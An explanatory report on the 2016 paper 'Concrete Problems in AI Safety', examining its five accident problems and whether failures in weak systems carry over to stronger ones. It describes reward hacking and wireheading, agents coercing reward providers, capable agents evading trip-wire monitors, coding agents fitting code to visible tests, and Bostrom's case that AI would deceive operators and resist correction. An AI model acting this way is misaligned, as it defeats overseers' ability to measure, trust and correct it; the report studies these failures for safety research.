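# Continuity assumptions in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016)

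## What did the paper propose, and what would continuity mean?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a survey and research agenda on how machine-learning systems can cause unintended harm. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford University and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. Christiano did a minor part of his work on it as a contractor, some of it at OpenAI. The paper came out on 21 June 2016. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems*, published the same day, Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote that the Google Brain researchers had led the paper.

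"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems that its six authors thought researchers could start experimenting on immediately, using the systems of 2016. They also expected these problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable and took on more important tasks. Together, these views imply a link between present and future AI. Work on today's clumsy robots is much more useful if their failures are the same kind as those of far more capable machines. Researchers have disagreed about that link ever since.

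### Machine learning and its accidents

The designers of a machine-learning system choose a numerical measure of success, called the objective function, rather than writing rules for everything the system should do. A training procedure then adjusts the system, usually over a great many examples, until it scores well. In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Amodei gave the examples of a speech recogniser, measured by the share of words it gets right or wrong, and a program that plays the board game Go, measured by its probability of winning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a room and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. It learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Because it acts in its environment, an RL agent can break things, while a speech recogniser only produces text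 that a person may ignore.

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, and they set aside privacy, fairness, security and economic effects as separate subjects. Accidents can be of any size, from a broken vase to, in principle, a catastrophe. They write that small accidents are a very concrete threat and that the risk of larger ones is harder to gauge.

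"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the designer's work went wrong. In the first kind, the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so the system does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In the second, the designer has the right objective, or at least a way of checking it, such as asking a person, but frequent checking is impractical, and the system extrapolates badly from the few checks it gets. In the third, the objective is right, but the system acts on mistaken beliefs because it has too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too crude for the task.

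### The five problems

The paper's running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. Suppose its designer rewards it only for carrying a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot has no reason to go around it, and knocking it over may save a second. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but an office contains more things the robot could damage than anyone can list, including electrical sockets and walls. Amodei and colleagues call such damage *negative side effects*. Rewarding one thing in a large environment amounts to indifference about everything else, so they wanted a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings. Such a penalty is hard to design, because if it grows with every difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot scores best by also stopping other people from changing the room.

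*Reward hacking* comes from a fault in how the task is measured. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If a designer notices that the robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans well, and rewards it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this last problem Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks success in ordinary conditions stops doing so once somebody optimizes hard for it. In a more drastic version, which researchers call wireheading, an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with the physical device that computes its reward.

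Side effects and reward hacking both come from having the wrong objective. *Scalable oversight*, which the abstract calls "scalable supervision", covers cases where checking takes too much time or effort. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone. Amodei's example of how fine the distinctions get was a concert ticket, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday and valuable if it is tomorrow. The robot could ask everyone in the office about every object, but, as Amodei told his interviewer, nobody would buy a robot that did. The designer therefore has to rely on signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these don't always match what the owners would say if they spent hours inspecting the result. The paper's main suggestion is a form of RL in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has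 to learn which of the easily checked signals predict it.

The remaining two problems arise during learning. An agent has to try new things to find better methods, but there are some experiments it should not run. A cleaning robot, for example, can try different mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. This problem, *safe exploration*, was the most studied of the five by 2016. Engineers could, for instance, program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too near the ground, whatever its learned behaviour. That works when the designers can list the dangers in advance.

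*Distributional shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. For example, a cleaning robot trained on factory floors could do a lot of harm if it used the same harsh chemicals in an office. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to perform well often in unfamiliar conditions and to recognise when they were performing badly, which existing systems did poorly. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings made many errors on noisy ones but reported high confidence in them, as some of the six researchers had seen in their own work. Amodei also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He attributed the error partly to training data made up largely of white faces.

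"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that few of these problems were new. It added the framing and a set of experiments that a graduate student could start on. One would put an agent in rooms full of vases, with a new layout in every trial, to see whether it learns to avoid breaking them without being specifically told to. The paper also proposed simple control tasks in which the agent sees its reward on a random tenth of its attempts, and a speech recogniser whose stated confidence stays accurate on accented and noisy speech. For reward hacking, it suggested building on the "delusion box", a simulated device with which an agent can falsify its own perceptions.

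### The quarrel over long-term risk

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" entered an existing debate. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of machines that surpass the best human minds in practically every field. He argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to take resources people are using, deceive its operators and resist correction.

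Many AI researchers had no patience with this. Conn, who had watched the White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, reported that speakers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to MIT Technology Review, some experts thought speculation about superintelligent software was harming the field. Christiano and Brockman mention a milder doubt in the OpenAI announcement, about how much safety research anyone could do yet.

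An open letter in early 2015 had tried to bring the two sides together. It rested on an article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and nearly 7,000 people had signed it by the time the article went to print. The article justified long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, a modest investment that makes sense if the chance of machines outperforming people at most mental tasks is more than negligible. It listed short-term and long-term priorities separately, but under the same technical headings of verification, validity, security and control. Under validity, the short-term list has a robot vacuum cleaner that earns credit for dirt collected, and so dumps its container and collects the same dirt again. The long-term list has sophisticated agents that manipulate or seize their own reward signals. The same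 kind of mistake thus appeared in both lists a year before *Concrete Problems*.

Amodei and colleagues went further and dropped the division. They wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and described its five problems as minor today but important for future systems. In the interview, Amodei spoke of a "middle space" between scattered technical papers on particular failures and the far-future thinking of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer at MIRI.

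People on both sides of the debate over long-term AI risk welcomed the paper. Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries, said of its six authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about the risk from advanced AI. Four of the six authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, so the paper's practical tone does not show that they lacked interest in the long term.

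### MIRI and agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked directly on the extreme scenarios. Its research programme, agent foundations, seeks a formal theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making that would hold whatever method engineers use to build advanced AI. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, name three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying goals worth giving, and making an agent that helps its makers correct their mistakes. Their six topics include decision theory, the learning of human values, and logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty arises because a reasoner can know exactly how a machine is put together and still be unable to work out what it will do. Ordinary probability theory assumes this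 never happens, and there was no satisfactory account of what probabilities such a reasoner should assign. Soares and Fallenstein justify starting with theory by pointing to computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer could build the full tree, but it gave later programmers something to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence, and expected it to help whether smarter-than-human machines arrived in ten years or a hundred.

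Amodei and colleagues cite the same experiment as Soares and Fallenstein, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set an evolutionary search to design a circuit that oscillates. The search produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of nearby computers. Amodei and colleagues treat this as one of many instances of reward hacking, and they see the spread of such instances across fields as a reason to provoke the failure in experiments and test remedies. Soares and Fallenstein use it to argue that good behaviour in tests cannot be enough, because a machine smarter than its makers might find strategies that no tester had imagined. People would therefore also need to understand formally why the machine should behave well. The radio alone does not settle who is right, since that depends on whether experiments with weak systems teach anything about strong ones.

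### Four claims about continuity

"Continuity" between present and future AI can mean several things. The four-way division below is this report's own, not Amodei and colleagues'.

- The same-methods claim: developers will build powerful future AI by methods like today's machine learning.
- The same-problems claim: failures that researchers can see or foresee in today's systems will recur in stronger ones.
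- The transferable-work claim: studying and fixing these failures now will help with stronger systems.
- The early-warning claim: dangerous failures will first show up in forms mild enough to learn from.

Some researchers had already stated parts of this openly. A MIRI speaker said at EA Global in 2016 that future general AI might plausibly share many qualities with the machine learning of the time, and presented a new agenda, separate from agent foundations, based on that premise.

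Reward hacking shows how some of these claims could be true while others are false. If engineers twenty years on still train their strongest agents by RL, and these agents still exploit faults in their rewards, the same-methods and same-problems claims are both true. But the remedies may not carry over. One remedy in the 2016 paper is the trip wire, a weakness that designers deliberately leave in the reward and monitor so that they can stop an agent that exploits it. Amodei and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable agent could see through the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm. The remedy would not work on that agent, and to that extent the transferable-work claim would be false. If weaker agents never hid their hacks in this way, the early-warning claim would also be false, because the damage would be the first sign of concealed hacking.

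Reward hacking also shows other ways in which one claim could hold while another fails. Engineers might abandon machine learning and still face the problem, since Goodhart's law comes from the study of monetary policy and does not depend on neural networks. They might keep using RL but learn to write rewards that no agent can game, so that the method continues after the problem is solved. Weak agents might hack their rewards harmlessly and conspicuously for years, giving plenty of warning, while every fix that worked on them failed on their successors. And a better way of testing rewards, developed on toy agents, might protect people against some other failure that had not first appeared in a mild form.

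The four claims are separate from the claim that takeoff will be slow. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and "slow" describes only how long that takes. It could last thirty years and depend on a new technique that made the lessons of RL useless. It could also last a few months, with systems built directly on today's methods that failed in just the ways researchers had studied for a decade beforehand. The early-warning claim is the easiest to mistake for a claim about speed, because a takeoff of a few months leaves little time to notice a failure and respond. But many of the warnings Amodei and colleagues had in mind would come before takeoff, from systems well short of human level, and a slow takeoff does not protect against a failure that capable systems conceal.

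## Why did the paper expect each problem to grow?

Amodei and colleagues give their reasons for the same-problems claim briefly, usually in a sentence or two beside each problem. Some reasons describe a mechanism that would cause more failures as systems or their surroundings grew. Others report a pattern in cases that engineers had already met, or draw an analogy with something familiar such as software bugs. A mechanism applies to future systems wherever its premises still hold, but an observed pattern may stop, and an analogy may fail in a respect that matters.

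### Three amplifiers

Amodei and colleagues begin with three trends in 2016 that they thought would make accidents more pressing. Reinforcement learning (RL) was becoming more promising, agents and environments were becoming more complex, and engineers were giving systems more autonomy, so that a machine might run an industrial process instead of recommending a setting to a person. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei mentioned Google's recent announcement that it was using RL to control the power in its data centres. Olah likewise expected the problems to matter as people applied AI "in more general circumstances".

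"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls each trend a "possible amplifier" and accepts that the problems can exist without any of them. Complexity makes accidents more frequent, since a crowded room has more to knock over than an empty one. Autonomy mainly makes accidents more harmful. A speech recogniser makes the same mistake whether a person reads its output or a machine acts on it, but in the second case there may be nobody in a position to stop the harm. Reinforcement learning makes some of the problems possible, because a system that never acts cannot explore dangerously.

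None of the three trends is an increase in intelligence itself. Most of this argument gives no reason to expect worse accidents from a cleverer robot in the same small room with the same limited control. The exception is a remark that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. Amodei and colleagues use this remark, together with the point about complex environments, to explain why so few people had studied side effects and reward hacking. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the thin record up to 2016 useless as evidence, since someone who thought these problems were rare because competent designers avoid them would expect the same record.

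### Side effects

The argument about side effects starts from what an objective leaves out. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 10 points for moving the box and loses 1 point for each second it takes. The path through the vase takes 4 seconds, and the path around it takes 5. The robot scores 6 if it breaks the vase and 5 if it goes around, so a robot that maximizes its score breaks the vase. (The numbers here and in later examples are illustrations; Amodei and colleagues give none.) The result would be the same if the vase were worth a thousand times as much as the box, because the score doesn't include the vase's value. The robot will go around only if it loses more than 1 point for breaking the vase.

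Since nobody can list every vase in advance, the paper proposes a penalty on change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote such a penalty as a formula. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

$r$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $d$ measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state $s'$, and the designer sets the weight $\beta$. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot also loses points when other people change things, so it would try to stop them. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the future under the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with the future under a very passive policy $\pi_{null}$, in which the robot might stand still. Changes that would have happened anyway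 then cancel out.

The designer has to choose the weight β carefully even when the baseline is right. Suppose moving the box counts as one unit of change, breaking the vase counts as another, and a robot that refuses the job scores 0. The path through the vase scores 6 − 2β and the detour scores 5 − β. If β is below 1, the robot breaks the vase, and if β is above 5, it leaves the box where it is. If β is between 1 and 5, it takes the detour, as the designer wanted.

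Amodei and colleagues raised objections to their own proposal. Standing still is not always passive, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They suggest replacing inaction with a policy that engineers know to be safe, though not very good at the task, and improving it from there. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room and measures distance. For example, a spinning fan can count as a constant feature of the room or as a source of endless change. Krakovna and colleagues found another problem in a simulated world where a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns its reward for taking the vase off. Since the vase would break if the agent did nothing, an unbroken vase counts as a deviation, and the agent can avoid the continuing penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after it has collected the reward.

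These objections concern only the remedy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalized the account of the problem and proved a result about it. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. People can name only some of these attributes to a robot, which then changes the world step by step to increase the named ones. If the process settles, every unnamed attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unnamed attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named one, so the process would not have settled.

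Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a service that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the designers reward only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers reward. This supports the expectation that side effects get worse with capability, because a weak optimizer may stop while total value is still rising.

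However, the theorem on unlimited losses holds only under three conditions. The neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough, which rules out a vase, since it can break only once. If any attribute runs to an extreme, people's well-being must eventually fall below any fixed level. And the designers must never revise the objective. If they revise it at regular intervals based on what has happened, people in the model can end up better off.

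A small experiment is consistent with the mechanism. *AI Safety Gridworlds (2017)* tested two standard RL algorithms in simple simulated environments. With some tuning, both learned to optimize the reward they could see quite well, but they failed the tasks in which that reward left out something the designers wanted, such as avoiding side effects. These environments are too small to show whether the failure grows with the size of the world.

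Amodei and colleagues add two claims that do not follow from the indifference mechanism. They expect side effects to be bad on average, since people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to spoil the arrangement than improve it. They also think side effects are similar across tasks, so a painting robot and a cleaning robot could share what they learn about not knocking over furniture. Both claims are plausible generalizations, and the second is why they treat side effects as one problem instead of leaving each designer to handle the side effects of their own system.

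The mechanism behind side effects gets stronger as the environment grows, because there are more things outside the objective that an agent can sacrifice for a small gain. Its main premise is that the objective omits those things, which Amodei did not treat as permanent. He told his interviewer that people who drive their children to school also take care not to run anybody over, because they have common sense, and that machine-learning systems lacked it "at the present at least." He hoped that later systems would have it.

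### Reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues list six sources of reward hacking, which they take to be general causes that make good objectives hard to write, rather than unrelated cases of a designer choosing a bad objective. A later survey, *AI Finds A Way (2026)*, divides reward hacks more simply, though the boundary is fuzzy. Either the reward signal is flawed and designers have to change what they reward, or the environment has unintended openings that designers have to close. Four of the six sources mostly concern the signal.

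*Partially observed goals* arise because a robot has to judge its success through imperfect senses, so it can sometimes increase its reward by closing its eyes. In theory, there is always a reward function based on the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. But that function often depends on long-term relationships too complicated to use in practice, so designers settle for a partial measure.

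*Abstract rewards* are needed when a task involves a concept that no programmer can write out as a rule, such as whether somebody has met a goal. A neural network may have to learn the concept from examples, and such networks make gross errors on inputs designed to fool them. A learned reward that depends on many input variables may be absurdly high along one of them, and an agent seeking high reward may find it. This source of reward hacking should grow as people assign more ambitious tasks, which need more abstract rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* makes a similar argument about systems with increasingly complex outputs. A system rewarded for novel scientific findings, for example, might gain most by falsifying its data.

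In *Goodhart's law*, the case of the robot that pours bleach down the drain, failure depends directly on the strength of the agent, because a weak optimizer may never leave the range in which the measure works. *Feedback loops* are a special case. If an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, more people notice and click on them, so a brief random burst of clicks can give one ad lasting dominance. The designers can then no longer use clicks to judge which ad is useful, because the clicks reflect the size of the type.

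The other two sources concern the system and its surroundings. *Complicated systems* have more places where a fault can go unnoticed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares this to software, where the probability of bugs rises steeply with length and complexity. Players of *Super Mario* had shown, for instance, that certain sequences of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. Amodei and colleagues expected the probability of a workable hack to rise in the same way with the complexity of the agent and the number of strategies available to it.

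A formula shows how quickly this could happen. Let an agent have N available strategies, let each have a small probability p of being a hack, and let these probabilities be independent. The probability that at least one strategy is a hack is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If p = 0.001, an agent with 100 strategies has about a 10% chance of having a hack available, and an agent with 1,000 strategies has about a 63% chance. The formula and its assumption of independence are this report's illustration, not Amodei and colleagues'. The assumption is too strong, because a thousand ways of covering the robot's camera all exploit one flaw, and fixing that flaw would remove them all. Better engineering could also lower p. If p falls to 0.0001 while the number of strategies rises from 100 to 1,000, the chance is still about 10%. The forecast therefore depends on whether the number of strategies grows faster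 than careful design reduces p. The formula gives only the chance that a hack exists. A more capable agent is also clearly better at finding one.

*Environmental embedding*, the last source, leads to wireheading. An agent playing a board game on a screen can only make moves, but one with a wider range of actions might tamper with the sensor that counts its score. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person, which is why Amodei and colleagues found this source particularly worrying. Wireheading requires only that an agent's actions can affect whatever produces its reward, so widening the range of actions directly worsens the problem.

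The sources offer different kinds of support for expecting reward hacking to grow. Goodhart's law describes a mechanism that strengthens with optimization, and environmental embedding describes one that strengthens with an agent's reach. The argument from complicated systems is an analogy with software bugs, although the counting argument gives it some independent support. The broad claim that hacking will become more common rests on hacks that Amodei and colleagues had noticed in many fields, from evolved circuits to advertising, which led them to conclude that the problem was probably deep and general. These examples show that the problem is widespread, but not that it increases with capability, because nobody had compared weaker and stronger agents on the same task.

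Steinhardt, one of the paper's six authors, later helped make that comparison in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The study used four RL environments with faulty rewards and varied the size of the agent's model, how finely it could choose its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the intended reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed in kind past a capability threshold, and the intended reward fell sharply. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), hacking occurred in 5 of the 9 settings that Pan and colleagues tried.

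*SpecBench (2026)* found the opposite trend in coding agents. The agents could see one set of tests for their programs, while the researchers held back another. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests, which suggests that they had fitted their programs to the visible ones. The gap between visible and hidden results shrank as models became more capable, as roughly measured by a general-knowledge exam, though even the strongest models still had one. The two results need not conflict. Pan and colleagues' agents learned from a faulty reward alone, so they could use extra capability only to raise that reward. The coding agents also had a written specification, and the stronger models were better at working out its purpose. The 2016 forecast is therefore better supported for agents that have only a reward to go by than for agents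 that can also interpret instructions.

Amodei and colleagues also expected hacks to get worse because they would be harder to repair. In 2016 engineers could usually find a broken reward in testing, or replace it after a temporary loss of revenue, though some hacks already went unnoticed inside larger systems. Agents that work over long periods would give a hack more time to do damage, and an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no incentive to give it up.

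### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is a problem of limited supervision time. Suppose a supervisor works 40 hours a week and needs two hours to inspect a room thoroughly, so she can inspect 20 rooms. If robots clean 200 rooms a week, she sees 10% of the work, and if they clean 20,000, she sees 0.1%. She needs quicker checks for the rest, and Amodei and colleagues point out that these make the earlier problems worse. In a thorough inspection, she would count a scratched wall against the robot. If she checks only for visible dirt, she ignores the scratch and also rewards a robot that hides the dirt.

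Amodei and colleagues use "semi-supervised RL" to mean RL in which most rewards are hidden from the agent, though researchers still judge it on every attempt. The simplest approach runs ordinary RL only on attempts with a visible reward, which is very slow. The research problem is to learn from the other attempts too, ideally almost as fast as if every reward were visible. In one version, the agent can choose which attempts to have graded. From a few detailed evaluations, a cleaning robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and usually good enough. It would also have to learn when these signals are unreliable. The robot would have an incentive not to hide a mess under the rug, because doing so makes the user's first reaction a bad guide to the real reward. Amodei and colleagues suggested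 a harder version with video games, in which an agent learns mainly from the displayed score but may also be able to alter the display.

A limited budget makes oversight hard as a matter of arithmetic, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives less reason to expect the budget to tighten. RL complicates oversight, and longer tasks take more effort to inspect, but checking may also get easier, and a large enough budget would always solve the problem as the paper describes it. Christiano described a harder obstacle in the Arbital essay *Scalable AI control*. A user who rewards a system for each success can judge its work only as far as they understand it. If the system is a world-class party planner, its training pushes it towards plans that look good to the user, which may not be the plans that make the best party. More hours of inspection do not help if the user cannot tell the difference.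 This obstacle plainly grows with capability, and the paper's section on oversight leaves it out.

The same section discusses hierarchical RL, in which a top-level agent assigns tasks to sub-agents and rewards them when they complete the tasks. The top-level agent can learn from rare rewards because the sub-agents get frequent ones. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues observe that the sub-agents may do things that do not serve the top-level agent's goal, just as an agent may fail to serve people. They call this an intriguing analogy but do not build an argument on it.

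### Safe exploration

Common exploration methods in RL, such as occasionally picking an action at random or treating untried actions as promising, take no account of danger. In a video game the worst result is a low score, but a robot can destroy itself or damage property. Amodei and colleagues thought more advanced methods might be riskier still, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan for some time can do more harm than one that makes scattered random mistakes.

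Engineers usually prevented dangerous exploration with hand-written rules, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it is too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues expected such rules to become inadequate as agents took on more complex tasks. An agent in charge of a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in too many ways for its designers to write a rule for each.

The difficulty of hard-coding against every failure depends on how many kinds of danger there are and whether the designers can name them. It does not depend on the number of possible situations, which does grow explosively. A grid with 20 on/off switches has more than a million settings, but simple limits may cover them, just as the helicopter's rule covers every position near the ground with a single condition. Amodei and colleagues say only that the space of failures "could be quite large" and that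 hard-coding against all of them is unlikely to be feasible. They outline a mechanism but give no evidence on how fast the kinds of danger multiply.

An example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that more capable agents might explore more safely. A person who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little knowledge to see which is safer. An agent that knows more about the world can rule out more dangerous experiments before trying them. The paper therefore expects this problem to grow because agents will be put in charge of more complicated things, even though better knowledge reduces it.

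The substitutes for hand-written rules have limits too. An agent can practise in simulation, but no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. It can explore freely within a region where engineers know that even the worst action does little harm, such as high above the ground, but only if someone knows where that region ends. It can also ask a person before each risky action, but it may need to take too many such actions, or take them too quickly, for a person to judge. Safe exploration is then limited by the amount of human supervision available, just as oversight is.

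### Distributional shift

Amodei and colleagues introduce the last problem with an analogy. People inevitably make mistakes when they first fly an aeroplane, visit a country with an unfamiliar culture or look after children, and the important and often rare skill is to recognise one's own ignorance. As evidence that machines lacked this skill, the paper cites the tendency of speech recognisers to make confident errors on noisy recordings. The paper's statistical arguments explain why the problem is hard to remove.

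Let $x$ be an input, such as a recording, and $y$ the correct output, such as its transcript. The system learns from a distribution $p_0$ and then meets a different one, $p^*$, for which engineers have many inputs but few or no correct answers. One common approach assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed and that the relation between input and answer has stayed the same:

$$p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$$

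Statisticians call this covariate shift. If it holds, engineers can estimate performance in the new conditions from the old data by importance weighting, which counts each training example $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ times. Suppose 10% of recordings are noisy in training and 50% are noisy in use, and a recogniser gets 2% of words wrong on quiet recordings and 30% on noisy ones. Its average error will be 4.8% in training and 16% in use. Engineers can get the 16% figure from the training data by counting each noisy recording 5 times and each quiet one about 0.56 times.

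The method breaks down when the two mixes are very different. If only one training recording in a thousand is noisy, each noisy recording has to count 500 times. In a set of 10,000 recordings, ten would supply half of the estimate, and one unusual recording among them could distort it badly. If the training data contain no noisy recordings at all, weighting can't make up for their absence.

A deeper difficulty is that engineers cannot test the assumption, because they would need correct answers from the new conditions, which they lack. A sheet of paper on a factory floor may nearly always be rubbish, while a sheet that looks the same on an office floor may be somebody's notes. Engineers could not tell the difference from photographs of the two floors, and importance weighting would produce a confident but wrong estimate. Amodei and colleagues considered this particularly serious for safety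 because the failure is silent. They also applied the point to safeguards. A robot may use its own trained vision system to check that its route is clear, and that check can also fail silently if the surroundings differ enough from the training data.

Other methods replace this assumption with different ones. Engineers can assume that their family of models includes the true relation, although reality is often more complicated than the family allows. They can also give up on accurate predictions and estimate only how often the system is wrong. This could work even on wholly unfamiliar data, where the system need only report a high error rate, but it still requires assumptions about the errors, such as that certain errors occur independently of each other.

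There is thus a strong reason for the problem to exist, since no method can extract an answer that the data do not contain, but the case that it will grow is weaker. One of the six authors had found that speech recognisers trained on many different kinds of recordings did better on new kinds, so wider training should make unfamiliar inputs rarer. But wider use takes systems into more unfamiliar places, and an agent's own actions can lead it into situations that its training never covered. Autonomy also makes each silent error more harmful, as in the paper's example of an agent that wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of power and overloads the grid.

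## What did the paper assume without argument?

In the sections on the individual problems, Amodei and colleagues explain why they expect each problem to grow. They discuss the general link between the systems of 2016 and far stronger ones in the introduction, the overview of the five problems, the survey of related work and the conclusion. They give it a handful of sentences, many of them framed as "we believe" or "we expect". They argue for part of the same-problems claim, assert the transferable-work claim, avoid the same-methods claim and only imply the early-warning claim.

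### Methods

Amodei and colleagues come closest to making the same-methods claim when they explain their choice of examples. They say that, for concreteness, they will discuss only RL agents and supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the correct answers. They accept that other paradigms are possible but think these two are enough to illustrate the issues, and that "similar issues are likely to arise for other kinds of AI systems". They give no reason there for thinking this likely.

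Amodei and colleagues never predict that developers will build powerful AI with the methods of 2016. They suggest that the method hardly matters, and if that is true, they don't need to assume that methods will stay the same. This is truer of some problems than of others. The paper's example robot breaks a vase because of what its objective leaves out, and the same would happen with any system that maximized that objective. Distributional shift is more closely tied to a method. They model it as a difference between the data a system is trained on and the data it meets in use, which would not fit a system that never stopped learning. They mention such systems but set them aside for simplicity.

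The definition of an accident also shifts. In the abstract, accidents come from the poor design of "real-world AI systems". In the introduction, they come from machine-learning systems, when people choose the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other errors specific to machine learning. A disaster caused by a future system of some other kind would not be an accident by the introduction's wording. This is probably loose drafting by six people who all worked on machine learning.

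*Demanding and Designing* (2021) compares "Concrete Problems" with the work of Stuart Russell, who called for AI researchers to rebuild their field on foundations other than reward maximization. It notes that Amodei and colleagues ask for more research on open problems without asking for new foundations. Such research is most useful if the existing foundations last.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue for the same-methods claim in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AI that matches the most skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They list "current paradigm continuation" as an assumption that could be false if progress by current methods stalled or a new paradigm replaced them. They argue against a stall on the grounds that past gains came from more computing power, more data and more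 efficient algorithms, that all three can plausibly keep growing at historical rates until about 2030, and that this growth will keep producing more capable systems. They argue against replacement on the grounds that current methods have a lead in expertise and investment, that continued progress weakens the incentive to fund alternatives, and that no mature alternative shows similar promise.

They also consider what would happen if they are wrong. A stall would make much of their research less relevant, but it would also remove much of the danger. A new paradigm would be worse, because many of their plans would no longer be appropriate. Amodei and colleagues could not have been expected to make the same case in 2016, because much of the evidence, such as the results of scaling up language models, did not exist yet. They could, however, have stated the condition and said which of their proposals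 would still apply if it failed.

### Problems

The same-problems claim has the most support, since the paper describes mechanisms, such as Goodhart's law, that get stronger as systems do. But the claim is limited to five problems. The paper's stated goal was to highlight a few problems "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems of the time, which excludes failures that only much stronger systems could produce, however dangerous. Amodei and colleagues expect their five problems to recur, but they do not say that these will be the main problems, and they refer in passing to others.

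In *New paper*, the July 2016 post that announced its machine-learning agenda, MIRI described two rules for choosing what to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* starts with the long-term problems that apply most directly to current systems, because these are the easiest to connect to existing research. Agent foundations starts with the long-term problems that people understand least, because these seem likely to need the most work. Both rules are about where to begin, so the paper's rule doesn't support reading its five problems as a forecast of what will go wrong with powerful AI.

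### Lessons

The claim that the work is transferable depends mostly on one sentence in the survey of related work. Amodei and colleagues describe MIRI's research as more philosophical than theirs and note that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. They say their own focus, the empirical study of practical problems, "is likely to be robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks", both short-term and long-term. They similarly write in the introduction that the better researchers anticipate these challenges, the better they will be at building useful AI. Both statements are plausible, but they give no argument for either.

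Open Philanthropy immediately relied on the assumption that researchers can learn something about strong AI systems from what works on weak ones. Karnofsky recommended the paper to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable it would be to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Experiments with vases and simulated robots can only provide that sense if the assumption is true.

Amodei and colleagues do argue for transfer between tasks, as with the painting robot and the cleaning robot, and their proposed experiments follow the same idea. A side-effects penalty would go from a toy room to a real environment and then to new applications. Experiments on learning from rare rewards would start with balancing a pole, move on to Atari games, and then try something like robot locomotion or industrial control. Each step makes the task harder or more realistic. But testing the claim that this work will transfer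 to more capable systems requires giving the same task to a weaker and a stronger agent, to see whether a remedy that works on the weaker one fails on the stronger one, and none of the proposed experiments does this.

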